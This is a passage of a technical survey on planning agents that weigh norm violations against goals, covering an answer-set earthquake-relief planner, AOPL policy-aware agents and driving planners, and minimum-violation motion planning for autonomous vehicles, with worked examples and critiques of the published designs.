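Suppose sensors report the shocks at 7 and 8 automatically, so plan 3 is no longer available. The agent must now either start the shelter at 9 and break the ban twice, for a total of 33, or give up the camp, for a total of 25. It builds the shelter. If the penalty for each violation were 10 instead of 5, building would be worth 43 − 20 = 23, and the agent would give up the camp. The two options tie at a penalty of 9.

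The journal version, *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017), suggests raising the penalty when an agent breaks the same norm repeatedly. A penalty of 5 for the first violation and 15 for the second would also bring the total down to 23.

More time would remove the dilemma. With 16 time units, the agent could wait until 12 to start the shelter, finish at 16 and get the full 43. Waiting doesn't lower the plan's utility because the formula leaves out how long a plan takes, which is a questionable omission when survivors have nowhere to sleep.

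### From the formal problem to a program

Shams and colleagues translate the problem into answer set programming. Three of the rules do much of the work:

```
{executed(A,S)} :- action(A,D), state(S).
:- inprog(A,S), action(A,D), not pre(A,S), state(S).
:- not satisfied(runningHospital),
   not satisfied(organiseSurvivorCamp).
```

The first rule lets the solver start any action at any time. The second discards a plan if an action is in progress while its preconditions don't hold, and the third discards a plan that achieves neither goal. Further rules keep each fluent true until some action ends it, bring a norm into force when its trigger finishes, and record whether the agent complies. The last lines have the solver maximise total value minus total penalties.

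Shams and colleagues prove that the translation is sound, meaning that every answer set encodes a plan that meets the formal definition, and complete, meaning that every such plan has an answer set. To prove completeness, they build a set of facts from an arbitrary plan, then check that the set satisfies every rule and that no smaller set does. The solver therefore finds all the plans that meet the definition and no others, up to a maximum length that the designer has to find by trial and error.

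The theorems cover only programs that follow the translation exactly, and the published example doesn't. Under the formal definition, the agent can't build a shelter once it has detected a shock. But it can't evacuate the area without detecting one, and no action makes "shock detected" false again, so the camp is impossible and the highest achievable utility is 25. The program in the appendix omits the precondition that no shock has been detected, so it finds plans worth 33 and 43.

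There is also a mistake in the line that adds up the goal values:

```
value(TV) :- TV = #sum{V: goal(G,V), satisfied(G)}.
```

As with weak constraints, identical entries count only once, and these entries contain only the value. If the camp were worth 25, like the hospital, the program would count 25 for the two together instead of 50 and would not rank plan 3 above plan 1. Writing `V,G` in place of the first `V` fixes this. The mistake doesn't affect the example, where the values differ, but it contradicts a third theorem, according to which the program's optimal answer sets always match the optimal plans.

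The evidence for the system consists of these proofs and the one worked example. Shams and colleagues call the program a proof of concept and report no running times, so it is unclear how it would perform with fifty actions and twenty norms. They describe how the agent should make a new plan when circumstances change, but they hadn't implemented that step.

### Two earlier approaches

In *Acting on Norm Constrained Plans* (2011), Oren, Vasconcelos and colleagues started from an existing plan and used norms to decide how to carry it out. Their norms restrict the details of an action. For example, a norm can require that any area the agent clears itself lie within certain coordinates, but it can't require the agent to clear one. The agent gains utility for each norm it complies with and loses utility for each one it breaks. It searches through the ways of executing the plan and the sets of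 norms it could comply with, and picks the combination with the highest total utility.

The test used a grid where an agent clears bombs. The agent gains 10 points for blowing up a bomb, loses 1 for stepping onto a dangerous bomb's square, and loses 100 for setting off an explosion too close. An agent that always follows the norms never moves when dangerous bombs surround it. An agent that can break norms steps onto one of the bombs and blows up the one on the opposite side from two squares away, for a net gain of 9 points. The two agents behaved differently only in this kind of situation, so the second did only slightly better in random worlds. Both took about 13 seconds to choose each action.

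Panagiotidi, Vázquez-Salceda and Dignum (2013), in *Reasoning over Norm Compliance via Planning*, took norms into account while constructing the plan. According to Shams and colleagues, their planner checks the agent's normative position after every action and uses a linear cost function to decide whether to comply. Shams and colleagues object that these checks take a lot of computation and that the planner can evaluate utility only one step at a time. The second limitation might matter for the camp, because the agent incurs the penalties when it starts to build at 9, but the camp has no value until the shelter is finished at 13.

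In *Introducing Norms into Practical Reasoning Agents*, Panagiotidi (2014) later translated norms into temporal logic and then into the planner's input. She tried the method on a scenario based on traffic laws.

Shams and colleagues present planning for several goals at once as their main advance over earlier planners of this kind, which dealt with a single goal. An agent with several goals can give one up to keep a norm, as the earthquake agent does when the shelter penalty rises to 10.

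### What a valuable goal can buy

Values and penalties share one scale, so a valuable enough goal can outweigh any norm with a finite penalty. Suppose the agent has 15 time units and must test for poison at time 0. If it shuts off the water in time, it loses the value of the hospital goal and gets 18 for the camp. If it leaves the water on, it gets 43 − 10 = 33 after the penalty, so it recommends distributing poisoned water.

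The designer could raise the penalty to 30, which reduces the second option to 13, and the agent would then shut off the water. But the designer would have to revisit the penalty whenever someone added a goal. If someone on the team, who may not know about the norm, later asks for a field kitchen worth 10 that also depends on the water, leaving the water on is worth 53 − 30 = 23, and the agent breaks the norm again.

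The penalty also applies only once. When the deadline passes, the program records a violation and ends the obligation, so the agent has no further reason to shut off the water, even after it has gained the 25 for the hospital.

Raising the penalty doesn't help if every plan breaks the norm. Suppose the hospital is the only goal. A plan has to achieve at least one goal, so only shutting off the water doesn't count as a plan. With a penalty of 1,000, the best remaining plan has a utility of −975, and the agent still recommends it. Allowing an empty plan with a utility of 0 would prevent this.

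Shams and colleagues want to let an agent break a norm to save an important goal. This seems right for the shelter, where the ban is a precaution and people need somewhere to stay. Their agent only gives advice, and each answer set records which norms the plan breaks, so the people in charge could reject the poisoned water if the program showed them this record along with the total.

Without such a check, the water norm is a better candidate for a hard constraint, which takes one more line:

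```
:- violated(n2,S).
```

The solver then discards every plan that leaves the water on past the deadline, however valuable the goals are. If the hospital is the only goal, it reports that there is no plan. Krzisch and Meneguzzi, in *Planning in a Normative System*, allow for both agents that aim for full compliance and agents that weigh the loss from a violation. Pardo and Straßer, in *The Goal after Tomorrow*, take the stricter view for ethical and legal agents, arguing that the planner should prevent foreseeable violations before the agent acts.

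## A driving agent that pays penalties for breaking policies

The earthquake planner can weigh one norm against another, but its notation has no way to state that one overrides another. Daniela Inclezan and colleagues at Miami University in Ohio have spent several years on agents whose rules can be weighed against each other and can also override each other. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) describes a planner for a self-driving car in a small simulated city. The car may break traffic rules, but the program adds penalty points when it does.

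They study agents that break rules because a rescue may require it, and because policymakers could use such an agent to simulate people who weigh up fines before deciding whether to comply.

### Permissions, obligations and preferences

The rules are written in AOPL, the Authorization and Obligation Policy Language, which Gelfond and Lobo (2008) defined in *Authorization and Obligation Policies in Dynamic Systems* for agents in a changing environment. An authorization permits or forbids an action. An obligation requires the agent to do something or to refrain from it, and another kind of statement lifts that requirement. Each statement can have a condition, such as a fire in the room.

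A statement that begins with "normally" is defeasible, and any other is strict. Strict statements override the defeasible ones they contradict. Between two defeasible statements, the author can declare a preference, as in this example from Inclezan, Harders and Tummala, in *A Framework for Defining Behavior Modes in Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, slightly simplified here:

```
d1: normally obl(not enter(R))      if fire(R)
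d2: normally not obl(not enter(R))  if fire(R), wearing_equipment
prefer(d2, d1)
```

An agent without protective equipment must stay out of a burning room. When the agent is wearing the equipment, the conditions of both d1 and d2 hold, but d2 overrides d1, so the agent can go in without violating any policy.

An agent can still break a strict rule, so a strict rule isn't the same as a hard constraint.

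In AOPL, forbidding an action and obliging the agent to refrain from it are separate statements, and neither implies the other. Deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation and permission, usually treats them as equivalent. Tummala and Inclezan believe that Gelfond and Lobo kept them apart to allow for different interpretations. A designer can link them with two extra rules. Without those rules, a policy can require an action and forbid it at the same time, which researchers call a modality conflict, and the solver finds no contradiction.

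*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) also uses AOPL, because AOPL describes policies more abstractly than answer set programming (ASP) does. A program still translates the policy into ASP to find which rules apply in a given state. If the policy is unambiguous, each single action in that state is explicitly permitted, explicitly forbidden, or underspecified (no applicable rule permits or forbids it).

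### Checking the policy first

Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, designed a program that looks for faults in a policy. Her example has four rules:

1. A military officer may not command a mission they authorized.
2. A colonel may command a mission they authorized.
3. A military observer can never authorize a mission.
4. An officer must command a mission if a superior orders it.

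If a colonel has authorized a mission, rule 1 forbids her to command it and rule 2 permits it. Gelfond and Lobo dealt with this by making both rules defeasible and giving priority to the rule about colonels. Inclezan objects that this leaves the decision to an engineer, who may know less about the army than the policy's author. Her program instead shows the author the English sentences for both rules and the facts that made them conflict.

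The program stores each rule as data, with a name, a condition and a conclusion. In the original translation, two contradictory strict rules leave the program without an answer set to inspect. In Inclezan's version, "permitted" and "not permitted" are two entries that can both hold, and the program can list the rules behind each.

It looks for four kinds of fault:

- **Inconsistency:** the rules that apply both permit and forbid an action, as with the colonel.
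- **Underspecification:** no applicable rule permits or forbids the action. The program reports either that no such rule exists or which conditions failed.
- **Ambiguity:** two defeasible rules disagree about an action and neither has priority, so the policy has several answer sets.
- **Modality conflict:** an obligation doesn't fit with the authorizations.

The program ranks modality conflicts by urgency. The most urgent is an obligation to do something forbidden. For example, a captain who has authorized a mission may be ordered to command it. Rule 4 requires the captain to command the mission, but rule 1 forbids it. An obligation to refrain from something permitted ranks second, and an obligation to do something underspecified ranks last.

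Each check covers one action in one state. A domain with twenty yes-or-no facts can have over a million states, so an author who checks only a few of them could miss a conflict. Inclezan reported no tests and left building a user-friendly tool for later work.

### How obedient should the agent be?

In *APIA*, Meyer and Inclezan (2021) had already built an agent that follows AOPL policies. Like a BDI agent, it works in a loop and persists with an intended plan. It treats modality conflicts as errors. Two hard constraints discard every answer set in which the agent must do something forbidden or must refrain from something permitted. If strict rules produce such a conflict, no answer set remains and the agent has no plan. But an obligation to refrain overrides a defeasible permission.

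The agent's controller also chooses how closely the agent should follow the policy. In one example, an agent called Alice wants to greet Bob, who is three rooms away. Her policy permits greeting someone who isn't busy, or someone busy if she has knocked first. On the way, she sees that Bob is busy. In "paranoid" mode, Alice treats underspecified actions as forbidden, so she makes a new plan and knocks. In "best effort" mode, she prefers explicitly permitted actions but doesn't require them, and she also knocks. In "utilitarian" mode, which has little to do with the ethical theory, she ignores the policy and walks in.

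If Bob is her supervisor and the policy forbids greeting a busy supervisor, knocking no longer helps. The paranoid Alice waits until something changes, and the best-effort Alice greets him anyway.

In a later planner, the group reduced these settings to three main modes. In safe mode, the agent breaks no rules and prefers actions that are explicitly permitted, even if the plan is longer. In normal mode, it also breaks no rules but prioritizes a short plan. In risky mode, it ignores the rules and looks for the shortest plan.

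*Architecture for Simulating Behavior Mode Changes in Norm-Aware Autonomous Agents* (Glaze and Inclezan, 2025) tests these modes on a mining robot that should collect gold, silver and iron in that order. In safe mode it may enter only low-risk squares, and in normal mode it may also enter medium-risk ones. Its plan takes 14 actions in safe mode, 12 in normal mode and 7 in risky mode, where it also ignores the order of the ores. If a controller switches the robot to normal mode after it collects the gold and to risky mode after the silver, it needs 10 actions.

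Inclezan, Harders and Tummala let controllers define their own modes from measures such as plan length and the number of forbidden actions. One measure counts the actions in a plan that are subject to a modality conflict. A paranoid agent accepts no such actions, while a cautious one tolerates them.

Tummala and Inclezan illustrate a defect in risky mode with a car going from location 6 to location 1. One plan drives through a crossing while people are on it. A second enters a street marked "Do not enter" and later drives at 65 mph where the limit is 45. A third takes the same street but drives the last stretch at 45. All three plans have four actions, so risky mode ranks them equally.

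### Three ways to incur a penalty

Tummala and Inclezan added one kind of statement to AOPL. For example, `penalty(r6(L), 3)` attaches 3 points to rule 6, which requires the car to stop at location L when pedestrians are crossing there. The program charges a penalty in three cases:

- a rule forbids an action and the agent does it;
- a rule requires an action and the agent doesn't do it;
- a rule requires the agent to refrain from an action and the agent does it.

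It records the rule, the number of points and the step of the violation. An action that breaks two rules incurs both penalties, whereas the earlier planner would have counted a single forbidden action. A violation that lasts several steps incurs a new penalty at each one.

The city has fourteen locations and eleven policy statements. The penalty for speeding is 1 to 3 points, depending on how far the car exceeds the limit, and the lower speed limits have a tolerance of 5 mph. The penalty is 2 points for failing to stop at a stop sign and 3 points for entering a "Do not enter" street or crossing on a red light.

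The program also measures how long each action takes. Driving from one location to the next takes 15 time units at up to 35 mph, 10 units at 36 to 55 mph, and 5 units above that, regardless of the length of the road. Stopping takes 2 units.

### From location 6 to location 10

The controller marks a situation as an emergency or a non-emergency, and this choice sets the priority levels of two weak constraints. In an emergency, they amount to:

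```
:~ add_penalty(R,P,I). [P@1,R,I]
:~ add_time(T,I).      [T@2,I]
```

In an emergency, time is on the higher level, so the solver looks for the fastest plan and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast ones. In a non-emergency, penalties are on the higher level and time breaks ties. The labels R and I make the solver count equal penalties for different rules or steps separately, which avoids the counting mistake in the earthquake program.

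Suppose the car has to get from location 6 to location 10. The street at location 8 has a "Do not enter" sign, and a school bus is stopped between locations 14 and 13 when the car would reach them. In an emergency, the agent chooses this plan:

| Drive | Speed limit | Speed | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 15 | 45 | 3 for speeding, 3 for the sign | 10 |
| 8 to 7 | 45 | 85 | 3 | 5 |
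| 7 to 9 | 15 | 45 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 to 10 | 25 | 85 | 3 | 5 |
| Total | | | 15 | 30 |

In a non-emergency, the car goes through 11, 12, 14 and 13 instead and waits at 14 for the school bus. The six actions take 15 + 5 + 15 + 2 + 15 + 15 = 67 time units and incur no penalty.

Under the published rules, the emergency plan isn't the fastest. Driving at 85 on the two roads with a limit of 15 would save another 10 time units without adding penalty points, because the penalty is 3 points for any speed 20 mph or more over the limit. The program may cap the speed on those roads, but Tummala and Inclezan don't mention one.

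Their rules also allow compromises that neither mode would choose. The two middle rows of this table aren't in the paper but follow from its penalties and durations:

| Plan | Penalty | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Long route, no violations | 0 | 67 |
| Short route within the speed limits | 3 | 55 |
| Short route, speeding only from 9 to 10 | 6 | 45 |
| Short route, speeding throughout | 15 | 30 |

Most people in a moderate hurry would probably pick one of the middle two plans. But the agent compares plans in lexicographic order, so in an emergency it would accept any number of points to save one time unit, and otherwise it would accept any delay to avoid one point. A weighted sum could choose a compromise. If each point counted as 2 time units, the four plans would total 67, 61, 57 and 60, and the car would speed only on the last road.

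Tummala and Inclezan suggest the simpler remedy of setting a maximum time and minimizing the penalty within it. With a limit of 60 time units, the car could take the short route within the speed limits and incur a penalty of 3 points.

### Violations that harm people

In the first version of the penalties, driving past pedestrians on a crossing or a stopped school bus cost 3 points, the same as exceeding the limit by 20 mph. An agent in an emergency would have done either to save time. Tummala and Inclezan therefore raise these penalties to a special value, such as 50, and add a hard constraint:

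```
:- add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H).
```

The solver now discards any plan that incurs this penalty, in an emergency or not. The number 50 serves only as a marker here.

In one test, the car had to get from location 6 to location 4 in an emergency while people were crossing at location 5. The earlier planner, in risky mode, produced a two-action plan that drove through the crossing. The new planner's plan stopped for the pedestrians and needed three actions. It still took only 17 time units against 20, by the paper's table of durations, because the earlier planner ignored speed and drove the second stretch at 15 mph.

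However, the new plan approaches the crossing at 85 mph on a road with a limit of 25. The constraint covers only a failure to stop, so the program treats the approach as ordinary speeding. In the model, the car reaches the crossing at step 1 whatever its speed, because durations add to a plan's total time but don't affect the step at which anything happens. The model also assumes that the car can always stop at once. A real car at that speed might not be able to stop in time, so the guarantee might not hold on a real road.

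Sometimes every available action harms someone, as in the trolley problem, the philosophers' thought experiment about a runaway vehicle. The hard constraint would then leave the agent without a plan. For such cases, Tummala and Inclezan replace it with a weak constraint:

```
:~ add_penalty(R,H,I), high_penalty(H). [H@3,R,I]
```

Level 3 ranks above both time and ordinary penalties, so the agent minimizes harmful violations before it considers either. It counts violations rather than people. The condition on a penalty can refer only to facts that never change, such as a speed limit, so the penalty for a rule can't depend on how many people are on the crossing. To distinguish a crowd from one pedestrian, a designer would have to write separate rules.

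Replacing the hard constraint with a weak one can also lead the agent to cause harm it could have avoided by giving up. Every plan must still reach the destination. If the only route within the maximum plan length passes a stopped school bus, the agent has no plan under the hard constraint, but under the weak one it drives past the bus. The weak constraint is therefore suitable only when refusing to act would also harm someone. The mining robot handles its goals more safely, since it can collect only some of the ores if its rules prevent it from collecting the others.

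### When one rule requires what another forbids

Tummala and Inclezan mention modality conflicts but don't work out what their agent does about one. The answer follows from the way it charges penalties. Suppose one rule requires an action and carries a penalty of p, and another forbids the same action and carries a penalty of q. Both rules stay in force, because AOPL's preferences apply between two authorizations or between two obligations, not across the two kinds. The agent then has two options:

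- do the action, break the prohibition and incur q;
- leave it undone, break the obligation and incur p.

In a non-emergency, the agent chooses the violation with the smaller penalty, provided the two plans' other penalties are equal. If p and q are equal, it chooses the faster plan. In an emergency, it chooses the faster plan and compares p with q only if both plans take equally long. The same reasoning applies when one rule requires an action and another requires the agent to refrain from it.

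Suppose the captain who has authorized a mission would be penalized 2 points for ignoring the order and 3 for commanding the mission. An agent in his place would ignore an order that lasted one step, but the penalty for an unmet obligation applies again at every step. If the order would stay in force for two steps, ignoring it would bring a total penalty of 4, so the agent would take command at the first step instead, assuming that this ends the order. A designer who compared only the two numbers in the policy would predict the wrong choice in the two-step case.

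If a rule has no penalty, the agent always breaks it in a conflict, because doing so adds nothing to the total penalty. An author who forgets one penalty statement has in effect made that rule optional.

Whether this improves on APIA depends on the situation. A car in traffic has to do something, and an agent that has no plan because two rules conflict may be more dangerous than one that breaks the less important rule. But APIA's failure to find a plan shows that the policy is faulty, while the newer agent carries on, and the only sign of the fault is an entry in its list of penalties. Running Inclezan's check beforehand would catch the conflict in either design.

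### What the experiments measured

Tummala and Inclezan compared their program with the group's earlier planner in two settings, averaging the time over ten runs on one computer. In the Rooms domain, an agent must cross nine rooms with locked doors, one-way doors, fires and contamination. The agent's rules include using a key before a badge and using the badge no more than three times. The new program took less than 0.5 seconds in all 14 scenarios, while the earlier one took 2 to 4 seconds. Tummala and Inclezan attribute the difference to the earlier planner's more complicated measures, such as the percentage of actions that are explicitly permitted.

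In the traffic domain, the earlier planner was faster:

| Traffic scenarios | Earlier planner | New program | After refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.6–1.8 s | 3.6–5.5 s | 2.6–3.4 s |
| 11 to 13 | 0.6–1.2 s | 12.6–18.6 s | 4.5–6.0 s |

The new program has to choose a good speed for every road, and the last three scenarios offered eleven speeds instead of six. Adding two speeds to the first ten scenarios raised the times to between 3.9 and 13.6 seconds. These are long delays for a car in traffic, especially for a city with only fourteen locations.

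The refinement makes the program skip a rule whenever the agent couldn't physically carry out the action the rule mentions. Tummala and Inclezan present it as a way to save time, but it also seems to correct a mistake. They write that the duty to stop for pedestrians applies only where the car is. The printed rule lacks this condition, so it would also penalize a car for not stopping at a crossing on the other side of the city. The refinement limits the rule to a car that could stop there.

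The evidence that the new plans are better consists mostly of examples. The earlier planner sometimes drove at 5 mph on roads with a limit of 25, because it counted actions and ignored their duration. The new one kept close to the limit, which is a clear improvement. But the published tables give only computing time and the number of actions, so they don't show how many penalty points either planner's routes incurred, or how long the routes took, across the 13 scenarios.

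### Ambiguous policies

The agent is guaranteed to find the best plan for its mode only if the policy is consistent and unambiguous. Tummala and Inclezan consider this restriction reasonable because an ambiguous policy usually reflects a design flaw, and they leave such policies to future work.

An ambiguous policy would probably make the agent too lenient. Suppose one defeasible rule permits driving through a park, another forbids it with a penalty of 3, and neither has priority. One answer set then applies the permission and another applies the prohibition. The solver searches all the answer sets for the lowest total penalty, so it can choose one in which the agent drives through the park, the permission applies, and the agent incurs no penalty. The paper doesn't discuss this case, but the result follows from combining ambiguous rules with a search for the lowest penalty.

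An unambiguous policy can still contain modality conflicts. If one strict rule requires an action and another forbids it, the policy counts as unambiguous because it has a single answer set, in which both rules hold.

### Who sets the penalties?

Tummala and Inclezan use the penalty scale from 1 to 3 only as an illustration. They expect domain experts and ethics specialists to set the penalties together, and they hope to work with ethicists on a better scheme. They also suggest exploring other approaches, such as the ethics of care, alongside their own utilitarian one.

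Even a small penalty scale can lead to behavior that nobody intended. The penalty for speeding stops rising at 20 mph over the limit, so a driver already going that fast gets no extra penalty for speeding up. In the emergency plan, the car drives at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit and gets 3 penalty points, the same as it would at 45 mph. Adding a fourth band for extreme speeds wouldn't change this plan, because time comes first in an emergency, but it would matter for an agent with a time limit.

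Penalties in points are easier to set than the values in the earthquake planner, because the experts only have to compare traffic violations with each other, not with the value of arriving. The controller weighs violations against time in a single decision, whether to declare an emergency. That decision may be easy for an ambulance with a dying patient, but neither setting fits someone who is late for a flight, and the controller would do better to set a time limit in that case.

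## Motion planning when no route obeys every traffic rule

Tummala and Inclezan's car chooses roads and speeds, but a real car also needs an exact path along each road. Suppose a truck has broken down in the car's lane, and a second truck has stopped a little further on. A traffic rule bans the car from the oncoming lane, so it can either break the rule or wait behind the first truck until somebody tows both away.

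Motion planning is the search for a path that a vehicle can physically follow. In minimum-violation motion planning, a program looks for the path that breaks the rules least when no path obeys them all. Two 2013 papers with several authors in common developed this idea but measured violations differently.

### Two traffic rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means that a condition holds at every moment and F means that it holds at some moment. Two traffic rules and the car's task look like this:

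```
lane:         G right_lane
sidewalk:     G not sidewalk
destination:  F arrived
```

Designers can nest the operators to put events in order. For example, `F (pharmacy and F hospital)` requires the car to go to the pharmacy and then to the hospital.

No route satisfies all three formulas. If the car waits behind the truck forever, it obeys both traffic rules but never arrives, and if it overtakes, it arrives but breaks the lane rule.

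### From a rule to a graph search

A program translates each formula into an automaton, a machine that reads a route step by step and changes state. The automaton for `F arrived` has two states, "not yet" and "done". It moves to "done" when the car arrives, and it accepts any route that leaves it in that state. The automaton for the lane rule needs only one state, with a transition back to itself for every step in the right lane. It has no transition for a step in the oncoming lane, so it rejects any route that includes one.

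The car's possible movements form a graph of positions, with a link wherever the car can drive from one position to another. The planner combines this graph with the automata. Each point in the combined graph is a position together with the current state of every automaton, such as "beside the first truck, not yet arrived". One point links to another only if the car can make the move and every automaton has a transition for it. Any path to an accepting point is therefore a route that obeys all the rules, and the blocked car has no such path.

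In *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues (2013) add the missing transitions to each automaton and assign each one a penalty. The lane automaton then allows the car to enter the oncoming lane with a penalty, and the path through the combined graph with the lowest penalty is the route that breaks the rules least.

### An ordered list of specifications

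Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, assign a reward to each formula. The planner looks for the route with the highest total reward for the formulas it satisfies. If a list of n formulas runs from most to least important, the designer can get a lexicographic order by setting the reward of formula i to 2^(n−i). With three formulas, the rewards are 4, 2 and 1:

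| Order of importance | Wait | Overtake | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination, sidewalk, lane | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 + 2 = 6 | Overtake |
| Sidewalk, lane, destination | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 1 = 5 | Wait |

A simple program would run a separate search for each subset of the formulas to find a route that satisfies it, which could take 1,024 searches for ten formulas. Tůmová and colleagues need only one search because they build a single automaton with a layer for each formula. A path collects a formula's reward by passing through its layer, which is possible only if the route satisfies the formula, and it can skip the layers of formulas the route breaks. The graph can still grow exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

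The paper mentions overtaking a parked car as motivation, but it tests the planner on a simulated military rescue. Two drones and a ground vehicle had to bring back three captured units, and the planner scored 10 for each unit rescued and 1 for each surviving vehicle. It sacrificed a drone and rescued two of the units, which was the most it could achieve. The paper reports no running times.

This method treats every formula as either satisfied or broken. Suppose the car can return to its lane between the two trucks and spend 8 seconds in the oncoming lane, or pass both before returning and spend 14 seconds there. Both routes break the lane rule, so they earn the same reward, as would a route that stayed in the oncoming lane all the way to the destination.

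### The level of unsafety

Reyes Castro and colleagues measure how long a violation lasts. They imagine erasing parts of a route until the rest obeys the rule. The route's level of unsafety for that rule is

λ = (the rule's weight) × (the shortest total time one has to erase).

With the lane rule weighted at 1, this gives 8 for the weaving route and 14 for the other. Crossing a line takes almost no time, so each crossing adds a fixed penalty instead.

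The designer sorts the rules into classes by importance. The planner adds up the levels within each class, then compares routes class by class in lexicographic order. If two routes tie on every class, it takes the faster one. The paper uses these classes:

1. Stay off the sidewalk (weight 1).
2. Don't cross a solid center line (1 per crossing).
3. Drive in the correct direction (weight 1), and don't cross a dotted center line (10 per crossing).

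If the line beside the trucks is dotted, the two routes compare as follows:

| Route | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weave back between the trucks | 0 | 0 | 8 + 4 × 10 = 48 |
| Stay out until past both | 0 | 0 | 14 + 2 × 10 = 34 |

The planner stays out. Without the cost for crossings, it would weave, because 8 is less than 14.

Waiting behind the truck is no longer an option, because this method only considers routes that reach the destination. Reaching the destination and avoiding obstacles are both hard constraints, so if the trucks blocked the whole road, including the sidewalk, the planner would find no route.

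### Random sampling and a golf cart

A real car can be in infinitely many positions, so no program can list them all. The MVRRT* algorithm by Reyes Castro and colleagues picks random positions and joins each one to nearby positions in its graph with curves the car can drive. It then checks whether the new position improves any of the routes already found. Reyes Castro and colleagues sketch a proof that the best route found approaches the optimal one as the number of samples grows, but the proof doesn't show how good the route is after a given time.

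In a simulation with two obstacles, the planner wove between them until the researchers added the rule against crossing a dotted line. It then stayed out instead of weaving back in, which gave a level of 84.1, compared with 87.4 for weaving. The printed formula for this rule has a misplaced bracket, so it forbids only crossings from right to left. The reported numbers fit a program that penalizes crossings in both directions.

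The search could also be slow in the simulations. In one test, the best route after 60 seconds had levels of (0, 0, 28.3) for the three classes. After 120 seconds, the planner had found one with levels of (0, 0, 1.6), which hardly broke any rule but took a long detour. In another test, the planner's first route crossed a solid line twice, and it took between two and five minutes to find a route with a single crossing (the text and the caption give different times).

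The researchers also ran the algorithm on an autonomous golf cart at the National University of Singapore. The cart drove at about 10 km/h, overtook a stalled car and returned to its lane. They didn't compare MVRRT* with another planner in simulation or on the cart, and they didn't report how often it failed.

### Rules without a complete ranking

The classes require a designer to rank or weigh every rule against every other. Censi and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2019 when they introduced rulebooks. In a rulebook, a rule is any function that assigns a number to an outcome, where 0 means full compliance and a higher number means a worse violation. Each rule can use its own measure, such as impact energy for collisions. The designer may rank one rule above another, give them equal rank, or leave them unranked. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under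 Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and of animals as an example of an unranked pair.

Route x is at least as good as route y if, for every rule that x breaks more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that y breaks more than x does. Suppose geese have settled in the oncoming lane, and the only other way past the truck scrapes a garden fence:

| Route | Harm to people (ranked highest) | Harm to property | Harm to animals |
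|---|---|---|---|
| Left, through the geese | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Right, along the fence | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The left route is worse for animals, and the two routes tie on the only higher rule, harm to people, so the left route isn't at least as good as the right. The right route is worse for the fence, so by the same reasoning it isn't at least as good as the left, and the rulebook can't rank the two. If the left route also endangered a person, the right route would be better.

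Giving the two lower rules equal rank wouldn't let a designer trade geese against fences, because only a strictly higher rule can make up for a violation. The designer would have to combine the two rules into one and decide how to weigh them.

The car still has to go left or right. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) suggests completing the order to suit local driving norms, so one region could rank animals above property and another the reverse. Its planner works only with complete orders. The planner gives each rule a reward larger than those of all lower rules combined, tries 7,776 preset sequences of steering and acceleration, and refines the best one. It produces about 7 to 10 plans per second. Like Tůmová and colleagues' method, it ranks routes by which rules they satisfy, and uses the degree of violation only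 to break ties.

### Degrees of violation in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) evaluates rules using measurements instead of yes-or-no facts. "In lane" becomes the distance between the side of the car and the edge of its lane, which is negative once the car is over the line. The standard measure for "always in lane" is the lowest value this distance reaches. A car that goes at most 0.8 meters over the line scores −0.8, regardless of how long it stays there.

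*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that combines the size of a violation with its remaining duration. In the paper's driving tests, each additional 0.2 seconds outside the lane counts about as much as another meter over the line.

They then sort the violations of each rule into numbered bands and compare routes in lexicographic order. In their example, a car approaches a broken-down vehicle, and the rules are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in lane, in that order:

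| Route | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Out of lane (0–3) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtake and return to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtake, don't return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Overtake, don't return, go furthest | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stay in lane, make little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hit the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The combined number is 32 × collision + 4 × lack of progress + out of lane. The terms for the two lower-ranked rules always add up to less than 32, so a lower number always means a better route in the lexicographic order. An ordinary optimizer can minimize this number instead of solving a separate problem for each rule. If staying in lane ranked above progress, the car would stay behind the vehicle.

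Halder and colleagues intend their minimum-violation planner as a fallback. A normal planner first looks for a route that obeys every rule, and another program may try to repair a route that doesn't. The minimum-violation planner runs only if both fail. A remote operator or an automated check should then approve its route, and without approval the car carries out an emergency maneuver that at least avoids a collision. In this design, the normal planner's failure serves as a sign that no route obeys every rule, though the planner may have missed one.

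### Tests on 1,750 traffic scenarios

Halder and colleagues wrote twelve rules and ran the planner on 1,750 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of simulated traffic situations. Their optimizer starts from one sequence of steering and acceleration commands and tries up to 1,000 random variations. It then moves the sequence toward the lowest-cost variations and repeats this for 20 rounds, making smaller changes each time.

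The usual method for lexicographic problems optimizes the most important rule, fixes the result, and moves on to the next. In a comparison, it took 4.9 seconds on average, against 0.38 seconds for the new planner, and found no route in 51.3% of the scenarios. The routes it did find were of nearly the same quality as the new planner's. The failures may be due more to the implementation than to the method, because the implementation used the same random sampling as the new planner and discarded every sample that did worse on an earlier rule.

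They also compared their optimizer with five others, which they tuned carefully and gave roughly the same number of samples. It matched or beat each of them in 74% to 93% of the scenarios. Frenetix, the strongest of the five, found a better route in about a quarter of the scenarios.

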